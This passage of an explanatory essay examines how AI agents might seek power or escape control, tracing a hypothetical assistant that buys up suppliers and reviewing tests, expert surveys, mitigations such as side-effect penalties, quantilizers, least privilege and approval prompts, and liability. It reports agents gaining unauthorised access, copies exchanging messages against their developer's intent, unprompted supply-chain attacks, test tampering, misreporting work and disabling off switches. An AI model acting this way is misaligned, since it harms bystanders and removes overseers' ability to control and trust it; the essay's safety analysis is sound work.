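Marklund and colleagues imagine a superintelligent agent, but much weaker systems could make the two changes in their example, and coding agents already tamper with the tests that grade them. The more doubtful assumption is that the utility would give one agent control of both the protection settings and the simulator, and let it change either without an engineer's approval. Doing so would be reckless, though a few years of falling outage figures might make it seem less so.

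### From one lorry yard to a shortage

The firm owner's assistant doesn't run a power grid, so its error has to grow through more steps before it becomes catastrophic. Suppose its purchase of the lorry yard raises her profits by a third, and she is so delighted that she lets it make purchases without asking her. It starts more copies of itself and looks for other districts where one yard, cold store or fuel depot serves everybody. Most of its purchases are legal, but some copies find a way to read a rival's files when those would help. Meanwhile, other owners have given much the same instruction to assistants built on the same model. Their copies bid against hers, buy up storage before anybody else can, and sell any idle stock. One winter a port closes for a week, and the hauliers and spare warehouses that would once have made up for the closure no longer exist.

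The evidence for the steps in this story varies a great deal:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success leads people to hand over more work | Observed | AI developers reportedly use AI for 75% of their new code (United Nations) |
| One user runs very many copies | Observed | OpenAI's tens of thousands of test agents |
| Copies obtain access that nobody gave them | Observed | The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins |
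| Copies manipulate people to get results | Measured in tests | 19 acts of social engineering recorded by the AI Security Institute (Hindustan Times) |
| Serving one user takes options from bystanders | Measured in small simulations | The box-pushing boards of Yang and colleagues |
| An assistant carries out a business strategy for years across many districts | Assumed | |
| Many owners' assistants make the same choices and strip out spare capacity | Assumed | |
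| Authorities do not intervene before people die in large numbers | Assumed | |

The early steps have been observed, but the later ones, where most of the harm occurs, are assumed. For illustration, if each of the three assumed steps had a one in ten chance of following from the steps before it, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Such a calculation can also understate the risk, because thousands of firms may use the same model, and the sixth and seventh steps are likely to occur together if a single model turns out to be good at this kind of strategy.

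"Social engineering" in the table means tricking people into giving information or access. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 recorded actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The counts show that models sometimes use social engineering to achieve a goal, but they don't measure how often it would work on a wary person.

Even the outcome in the last row falls well short of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places under different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically end humanity. Permanent disempowerment, however, would not require a shortage or any single disaster. If owners, councils and ministries came to depend on assistants they could neither understand nor replace, they might lose the practical ability to change course. Nothing observed so far comes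 close to that, because people can still replace the systems they use.

### How capable the system must be

No step in the table requires superintelligence. The assistant has to stay on task through long projects, use software well, and coordinate its copies. Researchers can measure some of these abilities.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for 80% success was doubling about every 4.2 months. If the 50%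 horizon grew as fast, it would rise from 16 hours to more than 250, or over six working weeks, in about 17 months. The United Nations panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months and expects that agents will soon complete software tasks that take people days or weeks, provided the trend continues.

With a 16-hour horizon, the assistant fails half of all 16-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to work unsupervised for that long and be right. It would finish about 3% of plans that required five such tasks in a row, if any failure ended the plan. In practice it can try again after some failures, so the true figure would be higher. But a failed attempt to buy a yard may warn the seller, a problem that rarely arises with failed code.

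The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR takes them mainly from software and research engineering, and they have a clear test of success and no opponent trying to make the model fail. There is no such test for a firm's position in its town, which depends on things like whether a councillor keeps a promise or a driver turns up for work.

Cyber capability matters more directly, because it lets an agent obtain access instead of waiting for an owner to grant it. The UN panel reports that on CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the success rate of the best systems rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Within weeks of testing, Anthropic's Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. These results show skill at finding weaknesses on request, but a result from the AI Security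 Institute, reported by The Next Web in September 2026, is closer to the threat model because it involves attacks that nobody requested. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. It looked at supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, so a single success can reach everyone who installs it. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed such an attack unprompted, on targets outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

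A simulation can show that an agent is able, and sometimes inclined, to carry out an attack, but not whether a company's security staff would have noticed and shut the agent out, as Hugging Face's eventually did. Defenders also have the same models. According to the UN panel, Mozilla used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser, and it fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. These tests also don't measure physical effects. An agent that broke into a water company's network would still have to get past valves, chemists and alarms to make people ill.

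Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to monitor and interrupt them. They add that neither has an agreed scale, so the gap can't yet be calculated. Time horizons measure one aspect of what AI systems can do, but no similar measure tracks how quickly banks, ports and regulators get better at stopping an agent.

Current models probably have the skill for most of the digital steps in the story. But no test has shown one running a profitable commercial campaign for months while people tried to stop it.

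### Reasons to expect smaller harm

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known general case against a sudden catastrophe. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. In their account, a new laboratory method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. The later stages go only as fast as human institutions change, and they are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

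The United Nations panel describes a similar chain from technology to economic effects, and lists what slows it: high initial costs, uncertain returns, unsuitable data and resistance to change. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The panel also notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. But these figures are limited evidence that AI will quickly be given wide access, because asking a chatbot about a rash is very different from letting it run a company's payroll.

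Gradual adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the paperclip story, arguing that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at minor jobs, so nobody would promote it to a major one. The argument works well for failures that hurt the person doing the promoting. The firm owner would sack an assistant that sold her own lorries to raise cash. But the purchase of the yard hurt the haulier, and to the owner it looked like excellent work. The grid agent would pass the same trial, since its outage figures improved each year. People remove systems that disappoint their users much more reliably than systems that harm bystanders or whose harm comes late.

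Physical bottlenecks slow everything in the lorry-yard story. A seller takes weeks to complete a sale, courts take longer, and running more copies of the assistant wouldn't make concrete set faster. An assistant trying to buy up depots across a country would need years, and would be dealing with lawyers, journalists and competitors throughout. This makes a quick catastrophe from one firm's assistant very unlikely. These delays offer less protection where software already controls physical equipment, as on the power grid, because the equipment is already built and the agent only has to change a setting.

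Institutions also notice and respond. Within about five weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC approved rules to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. Later that year it required firms with direct market access to have controls against runaway orders. Knight Capital was subject to that requirement but had not followed it properly when it lost $460 million, and the SEC penalised it for inadequate controls. Institutions have also started responding to AI agents. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can reach, and that India's central bank has proposed that financial firms be able to override or suspend any model. The same article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to August 7, 2026, the highest rate it had recorded.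 Some of that rise may reflect closer attention.

Together, these arguments count heavily against the idea that a single assistant could cause a disaster by buying what it needs. They are weaker against a fault shared by many systems that firms have already connected to something essential. Such a fault can stay hidden through years of gradual adoption and then appear everywhere within an hour, leaving institutions very little time to respond.

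### What the official and expert assessments estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ways. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

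The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary findings on July 1, 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Its members wrote that a growing gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Their summary doesn't estimate the probability of such outcomes. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

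According to the Hindustan Times, the panel defines "loss of control" as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July breach arguably meets this definition, because OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents for several days. It does not meet Bengio's, which is stricter, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control. Whether a loss of control has already happened therefore depends on the definition, even if the facts about July are agreed.

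Numerical estimates have to come from surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the five years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Knight Capital's loss would count as "severe", one level down, though it was less than a two-hundredth of the $100 billion threshold.

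The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level if governments and companies carry on as they are. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest chance, at 21.5%. AI misalignment, the category closest to the threat model, had a chance of about 17%.

These figures are surprisingly high, but there are reasons for caution. Saeri and colleagues say the figures measure what experts believe and are not calibrated forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their colleagues, and each rated only the risks they knew best. The threshold is also broad. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion in five years without any single error becoming catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the risks into one probability. If 18 risks at 10% each were independent, the chance that at least one came true would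 be about 85%, but a single disaster could fall under several headings.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. That much stricter definition explains part of the difference. Temperament may also contribute, since research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The specialists answered before the incidents of 2026, which may since have raised some of their estimates.

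The survey is more useful for comparing risks and scenarios than for any single percentage. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations" (reasonable and cost-effective efforts by governments and companies), the estimate for misalignment fell by about half, to 9%. The researchers did not specify these efforts or ask which would work, so the experts had to imagine them.

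## Limiting the goal, the optimisation and the access

The experts who thought that reasonable precautions would halve the risk from misalignment had to imagine what those precautions were. The firm owner needs specific ones. She could make her assistant less capable, but she bought it for its capability. She can instead limit the goal she gives it, how hard it searches for ways to achieve that goal, and what it can access.

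### Tasks that end

Suppose she replaces "make me as powerful as possible" with "raise the firm's profit by 10% by the end of June, spend no more than $50,000, and then stop". The assistant no longer has a reason to buy data centres that would pay off in ten years. It also gains nothing more by raising profit by 40%, so it no longer has a reason to choose a ruinous plan over a gentle one just because the ruinous plan is more profitable.

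An assistant with a limited goal can still choose a ruinous plan if that plan is more likely to succeed. Suppose squeezing three suppliers is 95% likely to meet the 10% target, and finding new customers is 80% likely to. An assistant that ranks plans by their chance of hitting the target will squeeze the suppliers. Each task in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach also had an end point, and this did not prevent the breach. An owner who gets her 10% in June will probably ask for another 10% by December, though she will have a chance to look at the suppliers in between.

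Agents also overstep on much smaller jobs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed the changes that each user had authorised, and a program compared the list with what the agent did. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change. For example, it might answer a customer's e-mail about an outage, as asked, but also comment on the company's internal ticket. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8%. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models completed most of their tasks.

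Most of these changes would do little damage. The benchmark counts changes made without permission, whether or not they cause harm, and the rate falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the organisation are counted. But giving an agent a finite task clearly does not stop it from going beyond the request.

### Uncertainty about what the user wants

The owner could instead have an assistant that treats her instruction as evidence of what she wants rather than as a final command. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both work to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine learns about them from whatever she says and does, and it can ask her questions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced a formal version in 2016.

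Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner would mind ruining the haulier, and that buying the lorry yard is worth 10 to her if she doesn't mind and −30 if she does. Buying without asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Asking first subtracts 1 for her time and irritation, but the assistant then buys only if she approves, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The assistant therefore asks, because 7 is more than 2. It has a similar reason to let her switch it off, since she would probably do so only if she had noticed something wrong.

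This protection weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. With the same figures, it buys without asking once it puts the chance that the owner would mind below about 3%, and if it is wrong, she finds out only afterwards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also cites work by Ryan Carey showing that the method depends on a correct description of the preferences a person might have. If every possibility the assistant considers leaves out the suppliers, no answer from the owner will lead it to take them into account.

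Current language models are poor at asking users to clarify ambiguous requests. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 45 of the tasks were ambiguous, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they made a change first in 38.8% of runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained versions learned to ask which contact a user meant.

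An assistant that keeps learning reduces the burden on its designer. Marklund and colleagues prove their information bound for an objective fixed in advance, and suggest that feedback during operation, questions to the designer and observation of the world could all supply what the first version of the objective left out. But the haulier has no say in this process, so if the owner doesn't mind ruining him, an assistant that learns her preferences perfectly will still buy the yard.

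### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalise large changes to the world without listing which changes are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. *Relative reachability* is the average, over all possible states of the world, of how much harder each state has become to reach:

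penalty = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. It is 0 if the agent can't get there, and 1 if it can get there immediately or, when time doesn't matter, with certainty. Suppose there are four states, all certainly reachable if the agent does nothing. An action that makes one of them permanently unreachable has a penalty of ¼, and one that makes two unreachable has a penalty of ½. Breaking a hundred vases therefore has a larger penalty than breaking one, because it makes more states unreachable. The two penalties would be the same under a simpler rule based only on whether the agent could return to its starting state.

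The choice of baseline affects what the agent tries to prevent or undo. If the baseline is the state of the world on the first day, the agent has a reason to prevent any permanent change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, such an agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a diner cannot eat it. The firm owner's assistant might similarly try to stop a supplier from retiring. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it may earn its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by following the consequences of each choice forward.

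*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with its task, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking a in s. The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

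Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: running a delivery business, holding cash and growing vegetables. If the assistant does nothing, it could achieve 4, 10 and 6 on them. If it buys the lorry yard, it could achieve 9, 6 and 6. The penalty is 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, which scales to 0.45 when divided by the do-nothing total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty reduces the reward for the purchase by about 0.30, so an assistant that expected a reward of 0.2 would do nothing. With λ at 0.2, the reduction is only 0.09, and the assistant would buy the yard.

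The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. A standard agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An agent with the penalty and a perfect model of its world avoided all three. It still finished its task in the worlds with the crate and the person, but in the world with the off switch it was shut down before it could finish, because it left the switch alone. Even five auxiliary goals chosen at random prevented side effects, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things. But an agent with the penalty that learned by trial and error still disabled the switch,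 and with λ above 1 it never finished its task.

Both penalties measure the agent's own options. The yard purchase triggers the second one because it gives the assistant more scope, not because it harms the haulier. If the assistant reported a paperwork error that made him lose his licence, its own options might hardly change, so the penalty might hardly change either. The power-sharing objectives described earlier do count bystanders directly. A penalty strong enough to prevent the harm may also prevent the assistant from doing its task, because the owner asked for a large increase in what she can do and the assistant does much of it for her.

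These methods have had little testing outside simulations. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to complex environments. But an agent that sends letters and makes payments has no list of states or table of attainable goals from which to calculate the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati tried a penalty modelled on this one with language-model agents, using scores from other models instead. They say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

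### Searching less hard

The owner could leave the faulty goal unchanged and limit how hard the assistant pursues it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents one such proposal, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her example of the problem is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring plan, however strange, whereas Taylor's *quantilizer* picks at random from the better ordinary plans.

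Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 plans of the kind a competent manager might propose, ranks them by score, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those at random. The fraction it keeps, q, is 0.01. Suppose also that one in a million ordinary plans is disastrous. At worst, all the disastrous plans score in the best hundredth. Choosing only from that hundredth makes each of them 100 times as likely to be picked, so the chance of a disaster is at most one in 10,000. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the assistant picked an ordinary plan at random.

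The attraction of this bound is that nobody needs to know which plans are harmful, or what the score leaves out. It fails in other ways:

- Ordinary plans can be harmful. Managers often buy out the only local supplier of something, so a quantilizer might well buy the yard.
- Risk builds up over many decisions. A hundred separate decisions at one in 10,000 each add up to about a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster needs three particular decisions in a row, each choice can make its step 100 times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely. A sequence that ordinarily happens once in a million attempts then has no useful bound at all.
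- The plans have to come from a safe source. A model whose training rewarded results at any price does not propose what a careful manager would.
- The assistant gives up most of the plans that nobody would ordinarily think of, which may include the most valuable ones.

Marklund and colleagues analyse a softer limit, asking what a restrained agent could do with an imperfect objective. They start with a baseline, P₀, which spreads its choices evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. The agent then chooses the spread of policies, P, that maximises

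λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P, P₀)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent has moved from the baseline. In this formula λ is the optimisation pressure, so a larger value makes the agent less cautious, the opposite of its effect in attainable utility preservation. When λ is zero, the agent stays at the baseline.

Under their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, a little pressure can help even when the proxy carries very little information. For any limit on that information, some proxy within the limit and some value of λ above zero give a better average result than the baseline. The main condition is that some of the baseline policies are better than others.

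The theorem shows that a useful setting exists, but not how to find it or how much it will improve the result. It also doesn't cover every proxy, so the one a designer has written may not be one that helps. Suppose the baseline spreads its choices evenly over 1,000 plans, and one of them, buying every yard in the county, scores 5 points more than the rest. The formula multiplies each plan's weight by *e* to the power of λ times its score. The agent picks that plan about 1.2% of the time when λ is 0.5, and about 96% of the time when λ is 2. If the plan is ruinous, λ stops being safe somewhere between those values, and the designer can't tell where without knowing how bad the plan is. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would pick it at most 10% of the time.

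Developers already limit optimisation when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version. They choose the settings by trial and error, which is reasonable for failures that show up in testing but much less so for rare ones.

### Narrower access

These changes to the assistant's reasoning would matter less if it could not pay for the yard. *Least privilege* is the old security rule that each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Under this rule, the owner could let one copy of the assistant read her post, another draft letters and a third pay invoices. No single copy could then find out that the yard is for sale, agree a price and pay the deposit.

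In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend such roles in a framework for organisations that use agents, partly because the roles contain the damage when one agent fails. They also expect significant risk to remain after an organisation has adopted several controls. Some risk remains because agents can get around controls. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and used credentials nobody had given them.

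Spending limits are simpler, but a badly designed limit can still allow heavy spending. A limit of $5,000 per payment does not stop a $40,000 deposit if the assistant can pay it in eight parts. A limit of $500 a day for each copy allows 1,000 copies to spend $500,000 a day. The limit has to apply to the owner's whole account, and the bank has to enforce it so that the assistant cannot change it.

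The owner might also let the assistant freely take any action she can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Editing a price list meets these conditions if no customer has looked at it yet, but a letter to a supplier stops meeting them once the supplier reads it. Even restoring a file can do damage, because it may erase a colleague's later work.

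Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels sort 536 tools that agents use into five classes, with 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 tools were rated harder to undo than before. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores an action by whether the agent could reverse it or compensate for it, and gives zero to side effects outside the system. Applied strictly, a rule like that would prevent the assistant from sending any letter on its own.

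### Approval, and the keyboard that sold itself

The owner can require the assistant to ask before taking steps she can't undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times. At that rate, an assistant that handled 1,000 jobs a day would ask about 1,575 times, and an owner who spent ten seconds on each request would need more than four hours a day. The same rule would have paused the harmful step in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the step. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a pause only helps if the person then makes the right decision.

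Users deal with frequent permission requests by approving them in advance. Mint reports that in September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had set its permission to "Always", thinking Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

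Robb had given a general answer, and the agent didn't need to break a rule to apply it to a price and an address that he expected to approve one at a time. According to Mint, Meta says Muse asks permission for sensitive actions such as purchases and keeps a record of what it does. These measures are sensible, but the record only helps afterwards, and the request for permission can become a formality if the user has already chosen "Always". The firm owner could make the same mistake at greater cost. If she chooses "Always" for paying suppliers, the assistant may treat the seller of the lorry yard as a supplier.

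A better permission would be narrower and expire. The user could let the assistant answer suppliers' questions all year, but require fresh approval for any new payee, any payment above $5,000 and any contract longer than a month. She would then get perhaps a few requests a week, which she might actually read.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Approval also relies on the agent to stop when it should and to describe its work truthfully. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on both. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. Days earlier, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents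 took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model in October shows that a leading developer will delay a product over this kind of fault. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard itself, so outsiders have little basis for judging how far the model fell short. Live Science describes the release as both scrapped and postponed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will release the model after correcting the fault.

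An owner can rely less on an agent's honesty by checking its reports against records it cannot alter. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, recommends comparing an agent's account with what the underlying system recorded. For example, the firm owner could read the bank's own list of payments instead of the assistant's monthly summary.

### What the limits cost

The evidence supports the objection that each of these limits makes the AI less useful to its owner. In a further experiment for *Task Success Is Not Enough*, instructing three models to confirm their actions cut unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13–17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered completion rates less, but the reduction in unauthorised changes was statistically significant for only one model. Marklund and colleagues likewise accept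 that limiting an agent's capability limits the value it can produce, and they treat achieving safety without that loss as an open problem.

A 15-point drop in task completion may be well worth accepting when an assistant is buying businesses, but not when it is rescheduling meetings, where somebody can fix a mistake in a minute. Most of what people ask of an assistant is finite and fairly easy to undo, so an owner could restrict the few actions that could do serious harm and still keep nearly all the convenience.

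Limits are harder to accept when competitors operate without them. If the owner's assistant waits until Monday for approval and a rival's doesn't, the rival gets the yard. The loss would be entirely hers, while much of the benefit of her caution would go to people like the haulier. Her willingness to accept limits therefore depends partly on whether she would have to pay for any harm her assistant caused.

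### Who answers for unintended harm

Criminal law is poorly suited to harm caused by an AI because liability commonly depends on what a person knew or intended. If an AI assistant breaks into the files of its owner's rival without the owner's knowledge, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

Civil claims usually require less. In negligence, a victim has to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and made Air Canada pay, although the sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts.

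Three parties could be liable for what the firm owner's assistant does, and more than one of them may have to pay.

The *user* is the owner, who set the goal, granted the access and took the profit. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so she would probably have to honour the purchase of the yard. A court might also find her careless if she had switched off approvals or ignored complaints.

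The *deployer* is the company that turned a model into the assistant and sold it to her. It chose the default permissions and the wording of the prompts. If an ordinary customer would misunderstand "Always", as Robb did, she could argue that the product was badly designed. In Robb's case, Meta was both the deployer and the developer.

A victim suing the *developer*, which trained the model, would have to trace his loss to a fault in the training, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records. But after the incidents of 2026, developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent exceeding its authority. A developer that found this fault in its tests and released the model anyway would have a particularly weak defence.

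The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some compensation claims easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not business losses such as a haulier's lost trade.

If the purchase of the yard was lawful, the haulier may have no claim against anyone, even though it ruined him. A victim who does have a claim can recover only what the defendant can pay. A firm with $20 million can lose at most $20 million, whether its assistant does $20 million of damage or $2 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives its owner no extra reason to guard against the larger loss.
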